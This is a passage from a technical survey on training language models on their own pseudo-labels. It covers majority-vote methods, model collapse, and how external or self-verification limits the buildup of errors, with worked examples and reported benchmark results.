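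The gain over TTRL, in which each model votes alone, ranged from 0.2 points for InternLM3 to 1.5 points for GLM-4 and Llama. Most of the average gain came from the weighting. With equal votes, Qwen and InternLM3 did slightly worse than with TTRL. The weights are a form of confidence, so a model that is consistently wrong has more influence than one that is unsure. On MATH-500, though, answers with more agreement were much more likely to be right. Training the four models together raised the accuracy of their combined vote from 48.7% to 50.9%, while training them separately with TTRL lowered it to 48.1%.

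### Are the models' errors independent?

The theoretical argument for RLCCF assumes that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero. Yuan and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to the models' different developers, designs and training data, but they didn't measure whether it holds.

Other measurements suggest that this assumption is too optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same answer substantially more often if they are individually accurate, or share a developer or basic design. Choosing more accurate models for a vote may therefore also mean choosing models that make more similar mistakes.

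*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while the usual range for human forecasters is about 0.1 to 0.3. Excluding questions whose answers might have been in the training data made little difference.

In the earlier example, two classifiers are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of examples. With a correlation of 0.77, the average in that study, both would be wrong on about 8%.

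The problem is probably less severe in mathematics than in forecasting. A surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, while models that fail a math problem can give many different wrong numbers. Still, models trained together learn from the same labels, which should make their remaining mistakes more alike.

### Votes on rephrased questions

The first version of *Co-rewarding* has the model answer both the original question and a rephrased version, then uses the majority answer to each as the pseudo-label for the other. If one wording leads the model to a wrong answer, the other may lead it to the right one.

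Qwen3-8B scored 81.2% on MATH-500 after training on MATH with this method, compared with 79.8% with majority voting. Adding only the rephrased questions to majority voting gave 80.2%. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the rephrasings, so the method had some outside help, but it wasn't given the true answers.

This version stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets the full reward for both wordings, so rephrasing the questions doesn't remove the incentive to collapse.

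### Changing how much each response counts

Peer-Predictive Self-Training, from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, changes both the source of the labels and their weight. Three small models from different developers answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier responses. The last response serves as the group's combined answer. For each earlier response, the program calculates

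r = log p(final response | question, earlier response) − log p(final response | question),

using the model that wrote the earlier response. This is its pointwise mutual information with the final response, and it is high if the earlier response makes the final one much more likely. The model then trains on its own response with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). A response that makes the final one 20 times as likely has a weight of about 0.27, while one that makes no difference has a weight of 0.5.

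Feng and colleagues describe this as correcting the less helpful responses more strongly. But the loss they give trains each model to repeat its own response, so a higher weight makes an unhelpful response more likely. Any correction probably comes from the last model, which trains on the combined answer at full weight. The order changes with each pass through the data, so different models can be last.

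The method still gave better results than fine-tuning on majority votes. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 18.6% against 15.6% on simultaneous equations, 28.1% against 26.2% on MATH-500 problems with whole-number answers, and 68.8% against 65.6% on arithmetic word problems. The models had trained on these same questions, without the answers. Feng and colleagues also prove that ability never declines under their method, but their equations only allow ability to rise or stay level, so the proof can't rule out a collapse in practice.

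In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) keep the majority vote but reward unusual reasoning more. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives a response that matches the vote a reward between 0.5 and 1, and any other valid response a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward is higher for reasoning that differs more from the other responses. EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for higher entropy and allows a single update to increase the probability of rare, highly rewarded responses by a larger amount.

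A wrong majority answer still beats a right minority answer under these rules, so the method doesn't directly improve the labels. It does preserve the chance of a later correction. Zhou and colleagues looked at problems on which Qwen3-4B's vote was wrong and measured the share with at least one right response. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL.

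The table shows accuracy after training on MATH-500 without answers, for one attempt and for at least one success in 16 attempts.

| Training | MATH-500, one / 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one / 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% / 89.6% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| TTRL | 79.3% / 83.2% | 7.2% / 29.9% |
| ECHO | 78.5% / 86.4% | 10.5% / 31.7% |
| EVOL-RL | 79.8% / 93.8% | 16.1% / 41.9% |

ECHO is a 2026 test-time training method that uses both entropy and confidence. It improved on TTRL in three of these four comparisons but was well behind EVOL-RL.

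Some of EVOL-RL's gain comes from better exploration in general. When Zhou and colleagues added its three components to training with true answers, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 7.1 points, even though there were no wrong votes to correct.

Another approach is to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. A student can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes, which gives the right answer by an invalid method. If most of a model's responses end in 1/4, majority voting also rewards a response that uses this method. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning is often wrong even when the final answer is correct and the model is confident in that answer. It proposes also selecting responses by the model's confidence in the reasoning. This could filter out lucky guesses, but a model that has learned an invalid method may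 be confident in that method too.

### Slower feedback

The second version of *Co-rewarding* takes its votes from a slowly updated copy of the model, much like the averaged teacher in Mean Teacher. If the model suddenly starts giving the same answer to every question, the copy's votes don't change right away, so that answer gets little reward.

Qwen3-4B scored 77.8% on MATH-500 after training on DAPO with this method, compared with 73.4% for majority voting and 83.6% for true answers. Combining the slow copy with rephrased questions gave 79.2%. With Qwen3-8B, a slowly updated copy gave 80.6%, compared with 78.0% for a frozen one. The updated copy's pseudo-labels became steadily more accurate, while the accuracy of the frozen copy's labels barely changed.

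The teacher keeps most of its old weights at each step, and the share it keeps rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. With this schedule, the starting model would still make up roughly a fifth of the final average after a run of about 300 steps. The teacher is therefore still partly based on a model that had not yet learned from its own votes, which may explain some of the stability.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, studied the collapse of Self-Rewarded Training on MATH using Qwen3-4B. Sampling more responses per problem could raise the best accuracy but only delayed the collapse. On DAPO, He and colleagues had found the reverse, so the effect seems to depend on other settings.

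Their own method takes a quarter of the responses in the vote from a slowly updated copy of the model. It also discards responses whose entropy is unusually low for that problem. The final model scored 79.75% on MATH-500, while training with ordinary voting peaked at 79.2% and ended at 47.5%. The main benefit is that nobody has to pick the best checkpoint before the collapse, which normally requires true answers.

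This slow copy keeps 99% of its old weights at each step, so after 500 steps the starting model makes up less than 1% of it. Bai and colleagues show that their method keeps working longer than ordinary voting, but mistakes that persist eventually reach the copy, as they do with other averaged teachers.

### Lasting improvement or delayed collapse?

Many of these runs are shorter than the roughly 1,000 steps that ordinary voting survived in He and colleagues' most stable setting.

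| Method | Length of training | Evidence of stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLER | Up to about a million samples | Accuracy kept rising as data increased |
| RLCCF | Three passes through 700 problems | No collapse, but TTRL didn't collapse either |
| Peer-Predictive Self-Training | Five passes through small test sets | Gains leveled off |
| Rephrased questions | About 300 steps on DAPO | Collapsed |
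| *Co-rewarding*'s slow copy | About 300 steps on DAPO | Stable while voting collapsed |
| M-GRPO | A full run on MATH | Stable while voting collapsed |
| EVOL-RL | Beyond 105 steps | Recovered from an early loss of variety, then leveled off |

RLER has the strongest evidence of lasting improvement. On DAPO, accuracy across checkpoints near its best one had a variance of 2.1, compared with 32.1 for majority voting. But given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 52.8% of problems at least once, down from 54.8% before training.

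The two slow-copy methods clearly delay collapse, but these runs can't show whether they prevent it. RLCCF and Peer-Predictive Self-Training provide even less evidence because they used small training sets, on which ordinary voting is also less likely to collapse. A better test would train on a large set for several times as long as ordinary voting takes to collapse, and use true answers only to measure whether wrong pseudo-labels become more common.

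## How far does external verification stop errors from building up?

External verification can stop a model's errors from building up only if the verifier detects them. Wrong outputs that the verifier accepts still enter training, and over many rounds the model tends to replace its own mistakes with the verifier's.

A verifier judges outputs before they are used for training, and it is external if its judgments don't come from the model being trained. Meta Pseudo Labels uses true labels in a similar way, to measure whether the teacher's pseudo-labels helped the student. With language models, the verifier usually judges each answer directly.

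### Generate, verify and retrain

STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023) are early examples with language models. Both repeat these steps:

1. The model writes solutions to questions with known answers.
2. A program discards every solution whose final answer is wrong.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the solutions that remain, including those from earlier rounds.
4. The resulting model writes the next set of solutions.

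Huang and colleagues used a similar procedure but kept the majority answer. Checking against known answers keeps a wrong answer out of the training set even when it is the most common one. Like the restarts described earlier, starting from the original model each time discards changes to the weights but not flawed solutions in the data.

Flawed solutions can get into the training data because the program checks only the final answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with sound reasoning in 40% of its solutions and guesses in the other 60%. Half of the guesses are right, so the program keeps 70% of the solutions, and 43% of those (30 of every 70) rest on a guess.

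*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. The model writes programs, and an interpreter runs them, with each program's output serving as its label. These labels don't depend on the model's predictions, however confident those predictions become. Training on these examples roughly doubled the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on a new exam.

### How independent are different checks?

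The table ranks common verifiers roughly from most to least independent of the model.

| Verifier | What it may share with the model | Errors that can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | Nothing | A valid proof of a theorem that people stated wrongly |
| Program tests | Nothing, if the model didn't write them | Faulty code in cases the tests don't cover |
| Human judge | Misconceptions common in human writing | Persuasive or subtle mistakes |
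| Stronger model | Training data and habits of reasoning | Mistakes that both models find convincing |
| The same model | All its weights | Mistakes that it makes again when judging |

A verifier can be completely independent of the model and still be too inaccurate to be useful. *Veritas* (2026) compares the official tests in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, with verifiers written by AI agents. The agents' verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official tests more often accepted wrong ones. Accepting a wrong solution is usually the worse mistake, as Tan and colleagues found with rewards, but a verifier that keeps rejecting the same kind of correct solution can also bias training.

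### How a model takes on its verifier's bias

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when a model trains repeatedly on outputs that an imperfect verifier has accepted. They used a linear model,

y = x · θ* + noise,

where x is a list of input numbers and θ* is the list of true coefficients. Real data provide a first estimate of θ*. In each later round, the current model generates new values of y, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and a program estimates the coefficients again from the accepted values alone.

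The verifier has its own approximate coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a value if

|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r × ‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, r sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for noise. The only feedback to the model is whether the verifier accepted each value. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose the true average is 10, measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, and a few real measurements happen to average 9.4. A program generates many values around 9.4 with the same spread. The verifier keeps the values within a fixed range, and their average becomes the next estimate. The table shows this process for two verifiers.

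| Round | Accepts 9 to 11 | Accepts 9.5 to 11.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 9.40 | 9.40 |
| 1 | 9.83 | 10.20 |
| 2 | 9.95 | 10.41 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 10.47 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 10.49 |

The estimate moves toward the middle of the accepted range because the verifier rejects more values on one side than the other. In the last column, the first round reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.20, but later rounds raise it until it settles at 0.50. Someone who stopped after one round would conclude that the verifier worked well.

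The verifier reduces variance, since it pulls different starting estimates toward the same point, but it can add bias. After one round, the expected squared error, in units of the noise variance, is approximately

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀,

where n₀ is the number of real measurements and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The other terms describe the accepted values when the current estimate is exactly right: m₁ is how far their average is from the truth, m₂ is their variance, and m₃ measures how lopsided they are. Without a verifier, the error of the first estimate is 1/n₀.

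With 100 real measurements, that error is 0.01. One round with the centered range and plenty of synthetic data lowers it to under 0.001, but one round with the off-center range raises it to about 0.13. A biased verifier that improves a poor model can therefore make a good one worse.

For the full linear model, Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds

expected squared distance from θ_c ≤ ρ^(2k) × starting squared distance + sampling error,

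where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, the sampling error disappears too, and the model converges to θ_c. It reaches the truth only if the verifier has no bias. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. In the one-dimensional case, they also show that a verifier that rejects only values on one side never lets the estimate settle. If it rejects only values that are too high, the estimate keeps drifting lower.

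### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network scored the generated digits for realism, and they retrained the generator on the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images, where lower is better. The best generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. When they retrained without this filtering, the images deteriorated badly.

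The verifier in the best run was trained on those 60,000 real images, so the filter gave the generator indirect access to information from far more than 500 digits. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an early plateau or a decline. Even the strong verifier rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate, which limited variety.

In a test on news summaries, a small language model was fine-tuned for 15 rounds on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Quality rose and then leveled off, while training without this filter produced no meaningful gain. The filter compared each summary with the human version, so the test supports retraining with a good verifier but provides little evidence about retraining with a biased one.

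### How accurate does a verifier have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that a verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. They studied a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited generated data. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the training set if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or equivalently if

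p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The trained classifier is perfectly accurate below this breakdown point and learns the opposite of the truth above it. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 75%. If 60% of the generated labels are wrong, a third of the labels it keeps are wrong, but the classifier is still perfectly accurate because most of the kept labels are correct.

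This is too optimistic if the errors cluster. Suppose that, for photographs of curled-up dogs, the same verifier is as likely to keep a wrong label as a correct one. The breakdown point for those photographs is then only 50%. If the model labels 80% of them as cats, "cat" is still the majority label after filtering. Yi and colleagues also object that treating generated errors as noisy labels ignores their structure.

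In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. It was accurate to within 1% on 20.2% of matrices. When it proposed 50 answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. But the network couldn't pick out the better answers, and the one it ranked highest was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

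A new network trained on 10 million unverified answers performed worse than the original network. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Verifiers that kept every accurate answer began to help once they rejected a little under half of the inaccurate ones, which corresponds to a breakdown point of about 65%. Since about 80% of the original answers were inaccurate, the formula is only a rough guide here.

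A model that is better at a task isn't always better at verifying answers to it. When Llama 3 filtered news summaries generated by a Llama 2 model, it did about as well as random selection, even though it wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Letting Llama 2 select its own most probable summaries worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that this selected examples that were easy to learn from. Llama 2 was also selecting from many more articles than it had first trained on, so the new articles supplied some outside information.

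### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), argued that a model's ability to improve itself depends on its generation-verification gap, which is how much better its answers get when it selects among them. If 50% of a model's single answers are right, and 60% are right when it picks the best of eight, the gap is 10 points. Training on the selected answers can teach the model to give them without selecting.

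Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how the gap changes during training. They write U_s for the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v for its uncertainty about the answers it selects. Uncertainty is the negative log of the probability the model gives to an answer, so lower values are supposed to mean greater ability. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the two quantities change at the rates

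dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b),

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b),

where α, β, k and b are constants fitted to the model and task. Because α is greater than β, ordinary answers catch up with selected ones. The gap shrinks exponentially toward b/k, and U_s falls by a total of

α/(α − β) × (starting gap − b/k).

For example, suppose U_s starts at 1.0, α is twice β, and b is zero. U_s eventually falls to 0.2 if the starting gap is 0.4, but only to 0.6 if the starting gap is 0.2.

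The curves fit ten rounds of training closely on the models in the main experiments, but Sun and colleagues chose the equations to describe the pattern and did not derive them from how networks learn. U_s also falls when a model becomes more certain of wrong answers, so the equations can't be used to distinguish improvement from confirmation bias. They therefore measured accuracy as well. On the questions used for training, Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K.

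They also replaced some selected answers with answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by an average of 3.35 points on MATH but lowered it by 0.77 points on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3 was 91.2% accurate on GSM8K, and Llama had already reached 88.7% by training on its own selected answers, so there was little left to correct. Adding the outside answers early rather than late in training made only a small difference.

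### Can a model verify itself?

In self-verification, the same weights are used to generate and check the answer, so the check isn't external. It can still add information when checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 24 from 3, 5, 6 and 8 takes some searching, but it takes only arithmetic to see that (8 − 5) × 6 + 3 equals 21 and is therefore wrong.

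They trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 puzzles and rewarded solutions that the model judged correct. Both ended up more accurate than when rewarded for certainty alone. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the models produced wrong solutions that passed their own check, but then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. This is encouraging evidence that self-verification can delay or avoid the usual collapse. Still, the test covered only one kind of puzzle, with an unusually simple check, and one base model improved with only one of the two judging prompts.

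Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used self-verification on harder tasks. Their model wrote up to eight solutions to each question and checked each solution in three ways:

- It inferred the question from the solution and compared it with the real one.
- It looked for errors of fact and logic.
- It judged whether the solution was correct.

It ran each of three checks five times, and a solution entered the training set only if it passed all fifteen runs. Training Qwen3-4B on these solutions raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026, from 50.8% to 60.4% on a graduate-level science test, and from 37.5% to 41.9% on a programming test. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at programming. Filtering with a single correctness question, asked five times, raised accuracy on the two mathematics tests by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 points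 for the three checks together.

These gains are substantial, but they come from a single cycle of generation, filtering and training, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors build up over many cycles. Lee and Liang also used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. They warn that the method could make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

Like a confidence threshold, repeated checks miss the mistakes that the model is sure of. If the judgments are independent, a wrong solution that the model accepts half the time has a 1 in 33,000 chance of passing fifteen checks, while one that it accepts 99% of the time has an 86% chance.

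Models can learn to judge their own solutions better, but this takes outside information. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right, using reference answers to check the judgments. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 21.7%, slightly above the 20.2% it reached when trained to solve the problems. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% when trained to judge its solutions and 38.9% when trained to solve the problems.

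Training models to solve problems didn't reliably improve their ability to judge solutions. After such training, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on judging another model's solutions fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training it to judge its own solutions raised that score to 65.7%. Sun and colleagues assume that solving and judging improve together during self-improvement, so their equations may not apply to other kinds of training.

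### When verifiers fail

Verification by a separate model helps less if that model accepts the same mistakes. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge school mathematics solutions from Qwen2.5 models without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model and 55% from a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model's mistakes were probably subtler, so a fixed verifier may catch a smaller share of errors as the model it checks improves.

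A stronger verifier fixed much of this but also rejected some correct solutions. On hard problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. However, it rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong.

Rajput and colleagues also trained the model on a stronger model's corrections to the solutions that the verifier had rejected. By the verifier's count, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round, but comparing them with the known answers gave error rates of 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, and the model got worse partly because the corrections were hard and in an unfamiliar style, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the accepted mistakes. It still shows how badly a team can misjudge its progress if the same verifier selects the training data and measures the results.

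Their theory predicts a lasting error rate of roughly the starting error rate times the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts. If 40% of answers are wrong and the verifier accepts 30% of those, about 12% of all answers stay wrong. Their tests with real models couldn't confirm this, because none of the training loops improved the model.

A verifier that works on one task may also fail on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) had smaller models that can read images answer each question four times, used Gemini models to score the responses, and trained the smaller models to favor the highest-scoring response over the lowest. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, one model gained 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on new ones. On MMMU, which covers many college subjects, six combinations of model and verifier gained an average of 3.52 points on the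 training questions but lost 1.42 on new ones.

The verifier was only part of the cause. Even when Lin ranked the responses by their true correctness, the gain was 6.67 points on the training questions but only 0.80 on new ones. Much of what the models learned from the training questions didn't transfer. The new set also had 200 questions, so a change of one or two points is only a few answers.

Lin separates the two problems by comparing directions of change in the model's weights, using two angles. The first is between the verifier's update and the update from correct rankings, and the second is between that correct update and the one that would help on new questions. If the angles add up to less than 90 degrees, a small enough step along the verifier's update should help on new questions. In one MMMU test, the correct update pointed partly in the useful direction (a cosine of 0.31), but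 the verifier's update pointed slightly away from it (−0.13). Training only on pairs in which the verifier was at least 90% confident in the preferred response raised the verifier's cosine to 0.22. Across the six combinations, the same rule turned an average decline on new questions into an average gain of 0.98 points.

Verification sometimes makes little difference. In one test in *UniEvo-VL* (2026), an image generator trained on its own corrections improved its score from 13.45 to 37.94 without a check that the corrected images were better, and to 39.37 with one. This was a single run, and the unchecked version scored higher at some earlier points.

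### Tasks without reliable checks

A computer can check some parts of open-ended research, for example by running an analysis or verifying a formal proof. No comparable procedure can decide whether a question is worth studying or an explanation is convincing. Yi and colleagues' theorem implies that repeated training on a judge's verdicts will reproduce the judge's opinions on such matters, though the theorem covers only a linear model. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), which names research-level mathematics as an eventual goal, recommends keeping independent checks where they exist and asking experts to review answers with serious consequences.

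One approach is to test the verifier before relying on it. In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worsen one property of a response, for instance by adding an unsupported claim. A good verifier should rank the original higher. They compare verifiers by the type of flaw each detects least often and choose the one with the highest detection rate there. A verifier that detects 75% of both missing content and unsupported claims is therefore chosen over one that detects 95% of the first and 55% of the second.

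The chosen verifier then guides one revision of each response and accepts or rejects it. Lessons from accepted revisions enter a memory that the model uses on later tasks, so a single wrong judgment can affect many answers even though the weights never change. Across six open-ended benchmarks, the responses Qwen3-8B produced this way beat its ordinary ones in 59.0% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. The verifier can still miss flaws that nobody thought to test for because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, success on deliberately spoiled responses carries over only if they resemble the model's real mistakes.

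Another response is to save human judgment for the cases where the verifier is weakest. *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models to reason about physical environments, argues that self-improvement stalls once the verifier reaches its limit. Its method uses the model's new failures to decide where people should help correct the verifier. This brings in outside information with less human work than labeling everything, but people still have to notice failures that the verifier misses. It would help to have experts judge a random sample of accepted outputs that is never used for training.

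*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use their own gains to produce further gains. Some retain useful changes, and a few have become better at improving themselves in limited settings. The survey finds no evidence yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, and lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints.
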